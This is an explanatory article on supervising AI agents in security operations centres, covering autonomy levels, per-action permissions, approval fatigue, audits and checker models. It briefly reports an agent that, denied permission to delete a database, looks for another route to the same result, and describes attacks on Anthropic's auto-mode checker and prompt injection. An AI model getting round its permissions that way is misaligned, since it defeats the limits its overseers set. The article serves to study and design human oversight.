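The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose skills they seldom use. When the machine does fail, they have to handle an unusually difficult case. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated system had usually learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that advantage.

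In a SOC, this could mean an agent closes the payroll clerk's easy alerts for two years, and then a person has to investigate the one it can't explain. If that person has only approved the agent's summaries, and hasn't investigated hundreds of ordinary logins themselves, they might not sense what is odd about this one.

Bono's trial offers a little evidence that practice matters more than seniority. Analysts with less than a year's experience had a recall eight or nine percentage points higher than the others. He thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing emails. If he is right, the experienced analysts had already lost some of this skill by moving on to other work.

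Analysts can quickly come to depend on a tool. After a few months with the Companion, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." But the same analyst said the tool left more time to investigate each ticket in depth. A tool that removes copying and pasting could strengthen analysts' skills if they spend the time it frees on investigation and not just on more tickets.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030 because they depend too much on automation and AI. The reasoning, according to The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*, is that executives will push for more automation to cut costs. This is plausible, but the figure is a forecast, and "erosion" could mean anything from slower log searches to an inability to investigate without an agent.

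### Where will senior analysts come from?

First-line triage is the work that agents take over most easily, and it is also how many analysts learn the job. Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes Gartner's prediction that security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028, and that AI-supported checking of cases will absorb the first-line role. In Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, two Gartner analysts say that automation is reducing junior roles while making companies depend more on senior ones.

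If both trends continue, companies will cut the jobs that train the people they are short of. Each company also has an incentive to let others do the training, because a junior analyst it trains may leave for a competitor. But the trends are one firm's predictions, and they don't show how many entry-level security jobs AI has already removed. A company with a large backlog of alerts might keep its junior analysts and have them investigate more of the alerts.

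Agents may change how the remaining juniors learn. Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* warns that junior staff will learn mainly from AI tools instead of from mentors and experience. Some people interviewed by Thurner and colleagues saw this as an advantage. The security chief of the large company said an AI training assistant had made bringing in new analysts much faster at an office with high staff turnover. An engineer liked having a searchable assistant because juniors could ask it questions, leaving senior staff free for other work.

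Faster training isn't necessarily better. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood the work well but learned the least. Testing trainees only with the assistant switched on wouldn't reveal this problem.

Practitioners also pointed out that junior analysts gain the most from an agent's help, but only experts can reliably spot its errors. The university SOC therefore gave the Companion only to analysts whom its managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job. The rule is sensible for a SOC that trains students, though new analysts work more slowly at first without the Companion and could still lose skill once they start using it.

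Analysts need regular practice without the agent to keep their skill. If each analyst spent half a day a week working alerts by hand, the SOC would give up about a tenth of its analysts' time. It could make up for some of that time by also using the sessions to measure the agent's misses, with analysts judging a sample of alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts. Live alerts won't provide enough practice with rare attacks, so analysts would also need simulations, which Bainbridge recommended for the same reason.

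None of these studies tested whether analysts had become worse at working alone. At the university, the Companion sometimes went offline for maintenance, and its regular users asked when it would be back. A SOC could use such outages, or schedule its own, to test whether analysts work as quickly and accurately without the agent as they did before they had it.

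## Which actions may an agent take without asking?

Letting agents suspend any account without asking would be dangerous, because an analyst can stop a mistaken action only if the agent has to ask first. But a fleet that asked before every log search would be useless, so each organisation has to decide which actions its agents must ask about.

### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed many numbered scales of autonomy, but they don't all measure the same thing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some rate how the agent performs a task, some rate the agent's role, and others rate the user's role.

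In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) adapts the autonomy levels used for self-driving cars to security tools. He rates a tool by which of four jobs it can do by itself: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them and mitigating them.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the person works without tools |
| 1 | Carries out commands that a person chooses |
| 2 | Plans, while a person carries out the plan |
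| 3 | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined cases |
| 4 | Does all four jobs, with human oversight |
| 5 | Does all four jobs in all conditions, without people |

Mayoral-Vilches puts the "autonomous" hacking tools of 2025 at Level 3 or 4 and says that no Level 5 system exists. His main example is XBOW, which searches companies' software for flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report flaws. He argues that a system is not Level 5 if a person can veto it at any point. He worries that buyers who believe the word "autonomous" will cut back supervision when they most need it.

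*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) rates the user's involvement instead. This table applies its five user roles to the payroll clerk's login.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The analyst runs the investigation and asks the agent for single searches |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the searches, and the analyst can take over the agent's share |
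| 3 | Consultant | The agent investigates and asks the analyst what is normal for payroll staff |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but needs a yes before suspending the account |
| 5 | Observer | The agent suspends the account, and the analyst can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues would place a simple program that closes duplicate alerts without human involvement at Level 5, because their scale measures only how much the user has to do. Mayoral-Vilches would call it mere automation, because it follows rules and doesn't adapt. His scale helps buyers recognize exaggerated advertising, but he designed it around tools that test systems by attacking them, so it doesn't cover actions such as closing an alert or suspending an account. The user's role is a better starting point for permissions, because a company can choose that role regardless of what the agent can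 do.

Neither scale has a clear place for a human on the loop who can reverse one action without stopping the whole agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes this arrangement. At Level 2 of its scale, the agent asks before each action. At Level 3, it acts alone within limits a person set in advance, while someone watches and can veto. At Level 4, people find out about the agent's actions afterwards or not at all.

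### Why permission belongs to the action

A single autonomy label such as "Level 3" doesn't show which actions a fleet may take without asking. One fleet may read logs and close duplicate alerts on its own, but have to ask before isolating a laptop and have no access to the firewall. Another fleet with the same label might be free to disconnect the payroll server.

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. The certificate would give buyers a useful upper limit, but that one limit would cover everything the agent does. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky can be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

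Ghanem sets a maximum level of autonomy for each action. For example, he would let an agent attack an isolated copy of a system without asking, but require approval before it attacks the live one. As Kale complains, the phrase "human in the loop" leaves open which actions need approval, who gives it and when the system must halt.

### Four tests and six actions

Four tests recur in these frameworks. Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action before the harm spreads. Blast radius is how much of the organisation a wrong action could disrupt. Confidence is how likely it is that the attack is real. The fourth test is what an attacker could do while the agent waits. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because an error that can be undone is only an expense.

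The last column of this table is a cautious starting point for an ordinary company.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | Cost of delay | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Nothing changes, but private data could leak | Small if access is narrow | Investigations stall | Alone |
| Close an alert | Yes, if someone notices the mistake | Potentially the whole company | Low | Alone for narrowly defined harmless cases |
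| Isolate a laptop | Within minutes | One employee | High | Alone at high confidence, up to a fixed number |
| Suspend an executive's account | Quickly, but a missed deadline stays missed | Everyone waiting for the executive | High | Ask |
| Change a firewall | Easily if the old rule is kept | Possibly every customer | Varies | Temporary blocks alone, permanent changes with approval |
| Merge a patch | Usually, but not any damage to data | Every user of the service | Usually hours or days are tolerable | Ask |

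Closing an alert is riskier than it appears in the table, where it looks like the safest change because anyone can reopen the alert. People undo only the mistakes they notice, and a wrongly closed alert rarely attracts attention. Ghanem lets agents rank alerts without supervision because ranking changes nothing in the company's systems. But if a team never reaches the end of its queue, ranking an alert last has much the same effect as closing it.

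Experts disagree about whether an agent may isolate a computer without asking. Kale thinks this should probably require approval. Ghanem would allow it even for a live server, provided the company has tested a way to restore the server automatically.

Wrongly suspending an executive's account can be harmful, and so can delay. A smaller action may help. The agent could end the account's open sessions and require a new login with a second identity check, which takes the executive a minute and removes an intruder who has only the password. An attacker who fakes suspicious logins to lock the executive out would also cause less disruption. Ghanem lists this danger among his criteria as "adversarial exposure".

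An expiry time can make a firewall change safer too. Ghanem allows an agent to block a suspicious address without asking if the block expires automatically, so that a mistaken block ends without anyone having to lift it. For patches, he requires human review of code that controls logins, permissions or encryption. The payslip patch would need approval under this rule because it changes who can open which file.

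Governments give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its examples of harmful errors, including system resets and the deletion of critical records.

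Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard than it seems if they all use the same model. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, different agent designs missed many of the same attacks. Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the first agent's mistakes by the rate at which it misses similar mistakes from other sources. If it missed 30% of the first agent's mistakes and 10% of the others, the ratio would be three, and the company should put little trust in the checker's approval.

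Under the guidance, companies should also make agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. Stopping is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but a security agent that stops may leave an intruder free to continue. A security agent's default should therefore depend on the action.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Many companies have no record of what their agents may do. In a SANS survey cited by Zeltser, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy. In August 2026, Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table for recording what agents may do, with one row for each kind of work.

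The matrix divides actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. An agent can have a different level of autonomy for each, from no involvement (L0) to acting alone with a later audit (L4). A change counts as a write rather than a delete if the agent could put everything back in the same system without a saved copy. Isolating a laptop is a write because the agent can reconnect it. Stopping a suspicious program is a delete because it destroys the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of the attack.

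Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers contains these entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reads alone; isolates with approval |
| Accountable person | SOC manager, or the on-call incident lead after hours |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
| Remaining risk | The agent isolates a machine the business needs; the help desk can release it in minutes |
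| Grounds for more autonomy | A quarter of accurate isolations |
| Grounds for less | Two false isolations in a quarter |
| Expiry | The company's default date |

If the agent earns more autonomy, it may isolate up to five workstations per incident without asking, provided there is a high-confidence detection. It still needs approval to isolate servers.

Each row names an owner, who answers for the agent's actions and decides whether to renew its permissions. Legal responsibility is a separate question. The duty comes with the job, so it passes to the owner's successor. If nobody renews the row in time, the agent has to ask before every action it used to take on its own, including log searches. Zeltser intends this to be annoying enough that the owner either looks at the evidence and renews the row or retires the agent. A significant change of model also reopens the decision, because the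 agent's track record comes from the old model.

The matrix is useful only if software or a manual check enforces it, and Zeltser acknowledges that few products can require approval for one class of action while letting another run without it. Fleets need particular care because agents pass work to one another. An agent that may only draft an email must not be able to get it sent by passing the draft to an agent with wider permissions.

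Zeltser also advises requiring approval for high-impact actions, or tightening their limits, when an agent reads text that an attacker could have written. Almost every security agent reads such text. Even if the agent is usually accurate, the limit of five workstations restricts what a successful prompt injection could do.

One weakness of the sample row is that it counts false isolations but not total isolations. Two false ones out of four would be alarming, but two out of 400 might be excellent. The values are only examples, and a company could use an error rate instead.

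### When is acting cheaper than asking?

A simple formula combines most of these tests. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the harm from a wrongful action and L the loss from waiting for a person.

If the agent acts at once, it causes needless harm only when there is no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the company suffers the extra loss only when the attack is real, so the expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when

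(1 − p) × C < p × L, or p > C / (C + L).

This is the earlier formula for containment, except that the loss from waiting replaces the whole benefit of stopping the attack. The figures in the next table are invented.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly isolating it (C) | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss from waiting (L) | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Act without asking above | about 4% | 80% |
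| Expected cost of acting when p is 50% | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting when p is 50% | $25,000 | $125,000 |

At even odds, the agent should isolate the laptop immediately and ask about the server.

A quick answer reduces L. If an analyst on duty replied within a few minutes and this cut L to $4,000, the laptop's threshold would rise to 33%. At night, with nobody on duty, L would be higher and the threshold lower. The formula can therefore justify giving an agent more freedom at night than during the day, although the agent's mistakes would also go unnoticed for longer.

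By the same formula, an agent can act without asking on weaker evidence when a mistake would cost less. Suppose wrongly suspending an executive's account costs $40,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $200,000. The agent should suspend the account without asking only if the probability of a real attack is above about 17%. If demanding a new login would stop the intruder just as well and costs $500 when wrong, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

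### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a reliable probability, and an agent's stated confidence may not provide one. The joint guidance warns that developers typically train language models to give answers people rate highly rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

An error in the agent's estimate matters little for the laptop. If the agent estimates 80% and the true figure is 8%, isolating the laptop still costs less than waiting. But if it estimates 85% for the payment server and the true figure is 60%, acting costs $400,000 on average, while waiting costs $150,000. An attacker might also plant evidence to push the agent's estimate over the threshold and make it shut down payments.

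The rule also fails when agents take many actions at once. Suppose a routine software update makes 1,000 laptops look infected, and the agents give each a 10% chance of being under attack. That is above the rule's 4% threshold, so they isolate every one. Because the alerts have a common cause, there is roughly a 90% chance that all 1,000 laptops they disconnect are healthy. If the cases were independent, about 100 of the laptops would be infected.

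The total would also be more than 1,000 times the cost of one mistake, because whole departments would stop working and the help desk could reconnect only so many machines an hour. If that total were $20 million and waiting during a real outbreak would cost $50 million, the threshold for the whole group would be 29%, and the agents should ask.

The remedy is to limit the number of actions across the whole fleet. Zeltser's limit applies to each incident separately, so if the update opened 200 incidents, agents could isolate five laptops in each and disconnect all 1,000. The orchestration software would need to count isolations across incidents and pause after, say, 20 in an hour until a person had reviewed them. This would slow the response to a real outbreak, so the company should decide beforehand who can lift the limit.

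### Widening permissions step by step

Brockman's rollout starts with the agent reviewing resolved alerts and ends with it closing narrowly defined false positives, which lets a team collect evidence before it takes these risks. A team can also start with a read-only scan of one code repository, then let the agent comment on proposed code changes without power to block or merge them, and then have it triage live alerts.

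Resolved alerts are a good place to start because the agent can't do any damage and the team already has verdicts to compare with the agent's. But a sample of 1,000 resolved alerts may contain no real attacks, so the team should add some known attacks.

It is important that the alerts in the last step are "narrowly defined". An alert about the backup server copying the payroll folder to its usual destination between one and two in the morning qualifies, but an alert that "seems low-risk" does not. When a definition is as precise as the backup example, an ordinary rule may work as well as an agent.

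Brockman's list ends with closing alerts, although he says OpenAI is connecting detections to automated responses. For containment, a company could follow Zeltser's approach and give an agent more autonomy after it has built a good record. How long that record must be depends on what share of isolations must be correct. After 20 isolations without a mistake, a company can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the agent's isolations are correct, if future cases resemble past ones. That is far above the 4% needed for laptops.

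For the payment server, the agent would need to make 14 correct decisions in a row to show that it was right at least 80% of the time. A company that faced two such decisions a year would wait seven years, and would almost certainly have changed the model by then. Staged attacks could supply some of the evidence, but many companies would have to keep a person in charge of the server because they couldn't collect enough evidence.

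The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but told organisations to start with lower-risk uses and make sure people can review and reverse what the agents do.

### Should full autonomy be the goal?

Some vendors want to move faster. Curt Aubley, who runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous defence, argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that it is time to take AI "off the leash". In a column for SC Media, he writes that defenders must respond to AI attacks at machine speed, "without a human in the loop". CrowdStrike's fastest breakout time, 27 seconds, supports his argument, since no analyst can see an alert and approve an isolation that quickly.

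In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, replies to such claims. He points out that fast attacks are much older than language models. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Average breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT appeared. He is less convincing when he plays down AI attackers. He cites a test in which a leading model failed to take over an undefended practice network in seven of ten attempts, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into a company's live systems.

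His best argument is that much of the delay comes after the SOC has confirmed an attack, while other departments discuss what to do, so faster triage doesn't solve the main problem. If that discussion takes 30 minutes and the average intruder moves to other systems after 29, the response comes too late even if triage is instant.

This is a good objection to buying an agent that only sorts alerts. It also supports automatic containment, because permission granted in advance would remove some of the delay he describes. He notes that alerts about someone extracting stored passwords from a computer's memory almost always indicate malicious activity, yet organisations send them through triage. Because p and L are both high in such cases, the right action under the formula is to isolate the laptop at once, and a fixed rule could do that without a language model.

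Others think full autonomy is the wrong goal. In *AI in the SOC*, Rowe reports that Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant wants agents to recommend responses while people control their execution. Petrillo argues that a SOC also has to deal with problems such as months of missing logs, explain risks to senior managers and judge unfamiliar cases. Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, is similarly sceptical of products that promise to clean up a company's security without staff involvement.

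Petrillo gives good reasons for keeping people in a SOC, but they don't show that an analyst must approve every laptop isolation. Aubley's argument about speed applies to urgent containment but has little bearing on deleting firewall rules or merging patches, which can usually wait. He also describes the systems he favours as "human-guided", so he may accept people setting the limits in advance.

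Ghanem takes this middle position. He thinks companies should give agents more autonomy when actions are reversible, an independent check exists and people would be too slow. He cites the AI Cyber Challenge final as evidence of what autonomy can achieve. Systems working there without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. But this was a contest, where a bad patch couldn't interrupt anyone's business.

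In his framework, people still decide what the system should do, answer for the results and keep the power to stop it from outside. They don't have to approve each action, but they have to set the limits, which can be contentious. For example, the head of payments and the head of security would probably disagree about what an hour without the payment server costs, and they need to agree on a figure before an agent needs it.

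## Can a few people supervise a large fleet?

Limits agreed in advance spare people from approving many actions, but someone still has to answer the remaining requests and check what the agents did on their own. A company can easily give its agents more work than its analysts have time to supervise.

### The cost of 247 approvals

In the example of a company with 10,000 alerts a day, the agent with a 2% false-positive rate flags 247. If an analyst has to approve each response and spends four minutes on it, approvals take about 16 hours a day, or two full shifts. Four minutes is enough to check the agent's evidence but not to repeat its work. Fully investigating all 247 alerts would take 309 hours, at the average of 75 minutes each in Prophet Security's survey.

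Attacks also happen at night. One analyst on duty around the clock would be busy 69% of the time. Even then, if alerts arrive at random, the average request waits more than four minutes for the analyst to start on it and more than eight in total for an answer, by which time a fast intruder may have stolen data. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week also takes more than four full-time employees, before counting holidays and sick leave.

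Reducing false alarms helps more than hurrying the analyst. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the agent flags 57 alerts, and the approvals take less than four hours.

### Approval fatigue

This arithmetic assumes that the analyst reads the last request as carefully as the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. It reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

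Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review would have added little to that check, since testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed.

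The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Analysts guarding a real payroll system would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has published a similar test in a SOC.

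Fatigue could also cause a different mistake there. Most requests in Claude Code should be approved, but four out of five alerts flagged at the 2% rate are harmless, so an analyst should refuse most of the containment requests based on them. A tired analyst might start refusing by habit and leave an intruder connected.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they are more likely to let it run without approving each action. In Anthropic's 2026 study of how people use agents, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes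 wrong. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users notice in time.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Still, an analyst may do better reviewing one plan to isolate five laptops, with the evidence for each, than answering five separate requests.

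Asking a human to review fewer actions could even make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each one, down to a minimum of 20%. A filter selected which of 125 agent actions to send to this reviewer. When it sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. The result follows largely from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and Turan didn't fit the fatigue curve to real people. But it shows that extra requests can let more dangerous actions through, even when each request seems sensible.

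A company may not notice that it has passed this point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any failure gets through. The approval log would still show a person's name beside every decision.

### Brandwine's argument and the replies

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks companies should stop relying on this kind of approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his interview with The Register. He bases his argument on "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. For example, a nurse responds to every alarm on their first day in an emergency room. After weeks of false alarms, staff become less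 careful, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine says people who repeatedly approve agents' actions follow the same pattern, doing a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

His alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a person remains responsible for an agent without approving its every step. Each agent has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on behalf of Eric. Amazon also limits agents with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task.

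The permissions matter most here because they can prevent damage. A log and a responsible owner help only afterward, though they can also make the owner more careful beforehand. Brandwine concedes that none of these controls is foolproof. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission to delete it, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He says agents behave much better when Amazon explains why an action is forbidden. Such explanations help, but a company shouldn't depend on them to protect its database.

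In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Google Cloud's Francis deSouza says that keeping a human in the loop is too slow for many defence processes during an attack by agents. PayPal's security chief says the company has removed people from "some high-confidence use cases". Erez Yalon of the security firm Checkmarx replies that many organisations are too immature to let AI control their security. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society says he wouldn't let an agent lead its defence today, though he is preparing for the possibility.

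*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames the difficulty of supervising agents on the design of the tools as well as human nature. It argues that people can supervise an agent only if they can see what it is doing without relying on the agent's own account. The university SOC's experience supports this, since analysts hardly used the Companion until it showed them screenshots of the original sources.

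Amazon added extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of incidents, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, although the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools. These reviews are largely consistent with Brandwine's view. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that he objects to approvals at high speed but does not want to abolish human supervision. A senior engineer reviewing a code change has time to think, unlike an analyst approving several actions a minute.

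His argument is therefore strong against asking an analyst to approve 247 similar responses a day, but much weaker against asking the head of payments before an agent disconnects the payment server. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness, but it still calls for agents to pause before consequential actions until a person records a decision. Companies can require these decisions and avoid approval fatigue if they keep such actions rare.

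### Checking the agents' work afterwards

Analysts who approve fewer actions have more time to check what agents did alone, but random checks rarely find a missed attack. In the 10,000-alert example, about one in 3,900 closed alerts is a missed attack. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, analysts would need to recheck about 11,700 closed alerts, which is more than the agent closes in a day. At four minutes each, that would take 780 hours, or about four months for one analyst rechecking 100 a day, which is nearly a full shift's work.

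Finding no attacks in a sample would also prove little. If 300 randomly chosen closed alerts contained none, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of all closed alerts were attacks, which could still mean up to 97 missed attacks a day.

Random audits are better at detecting a collapse in the agent's performance. Suppose a faulty instruction makes the agent close every alert, including all 50 attacks. One in 200 closed alerts would then be an attack, and a random sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. An audit of 100 closed alerts a day would probably reveal the problem within a week.

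Analysts can find more mistakes by looking where agents tend to make them. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five common agent designs retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, and that they often dismissed attacks after empty searches. Suppose 5% of closed alerts followed an empty search, and these contained half of the missed attacks. One in 390 of these alerts would be an attack, so analysts would need to check only about 1,170 of them, a tenth as many as in a random audit. They could also first check alerts about administrators' accounts or the payroll server, where a miss would do the most damage.

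The company must correct for this selection when it estimates the total number of missed attacks. If analysts check half of the high-risk group and 1% of the rest, each missed attack they find in the high-risk group represents about two, and each one they find elsewhere represents about 100. The company should always check some of the rest, because the agent may start making unexpected mistakes there.

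Because real attacks are scarce, the security team can add staged ones to the live queue and count how many the agent catches. If it catches all of the first 59, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks like those. At five tests a day, this takes 12 days. The team could also send analysts planted requests, such as one to isolate a healthy server, which would reveal approval fatigue much as Anthropic's experiment did. Neither the agent nor the analyst should be able to tell which cases are tests, but someone else must know, so that nobody shuts down a real system because of a test.

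The team should hold back some staged attacks so that it doesn't tune the agent to the whole test. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode, it showed Anthropic some successful attacks but kept others secret. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, the new version caught about half of the secret attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate across the shared and secret attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

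Incidents discovered later provide real examples of attacks the agents missed. If the company learns in June that someone stole the payroll clerk's password in March, it can look up the login alert the agent closed and read the agent's reasons for closing it. This takes little work, but it is possible only if the company has kept the records, and it reveals only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Discovery can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model that missed the attack.

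Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk proposes a simpler test in IT Brew. A company would log every decision its agents make, have a person check whether they would have made the same one, and remove the human once agreement is close enough to 100%. This test could be badly misleading for triage, because an agent that closed every alert would still score 99.5% in the 10,000-alert example. The company should measure agreement on attacks separately, using planted attacks if it has too few real ones.

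### Agents that check other agents

A second agent could recheck all the closed alerts without spending 780 hours of analysts' time, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each agent misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their mistakes have correlation r, the share that both miss is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9.

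| Correlation | Errors both agents miss | Share of the first agent's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 0.46 | 5.1% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The middle rows are realistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 recent models on two sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Choosing a model from a different provider lowered the correlation only slightly. On the set with the higher average, it was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On about 3% of questions, all 15 models were wrong, so even 14 extra checkers would not have produced a right answer. These were exam questions, and errors in security work may overlap more than this or less.

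More capable models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models also tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

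A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority didn't always choose it. A SOC could instead send an alert to an analyst whenever the agents disagree, though that would take up the analyst time it was trying to save.

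Still, adding a different model as a reviewer can help. Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude for *When Does a Second Model Help?* Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

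A company that wants a dissimilar checker could compare what the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the responses of 38 models in pairs. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs of models failed together about half as often as the most similar pairs. The overall relationship between dissimilarity and shared failure was modest, so the method could help a company shortlist checkers, but the company would still need to test them on its own alerts.

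Separating the checker from the first agent's reasoning also helps, even when both use the same model. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that checked its own verdicts by asking itself questions corrected 25 mistakes but turned 132 correct verdicts into errors. AIDA's separate judge corrected 31 mistakes and introduced none. Anthropic's checker for auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving a command. The checker performed worse when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and the results of the agent's searches.

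The checker still missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a sample of real cases, though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

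People may be useful checkers because they make different mistakes from agents. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which the errors of doctors and models overlapped less than those of different models. But the order of review may matter. In a sample of 58 cases from another study, a model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. Judging a case before seeing the other's verdict helps analysts, and may therefore help agents too.

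### Stopping a fleet

Checking a sample of past decisions is too slow to stop a fleet that is already doing damage. Suppose a faulty instruction makes agents isolate 20 healthy laptops a minute. An analyst notices after ten minutes, then needs another 20 minutes to reach a manager with authority to stop them. By then, the agents have disconnected 600 laptops. The total would be 200 if the analyst could stop the agents directly, and 20 if the orchestration software paused them automatically after 20 isolations in an hour.

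The analyst on duty should be able to halt the fleet without asking, including at night. A mistaken halt slows the defence for a while, but waiting for permission can do much more harm. Restarting can require a more senior person and some evidence that the problem that prompted the halt is gone. According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do. Those named should include someone on every shift who can halt the fleet.

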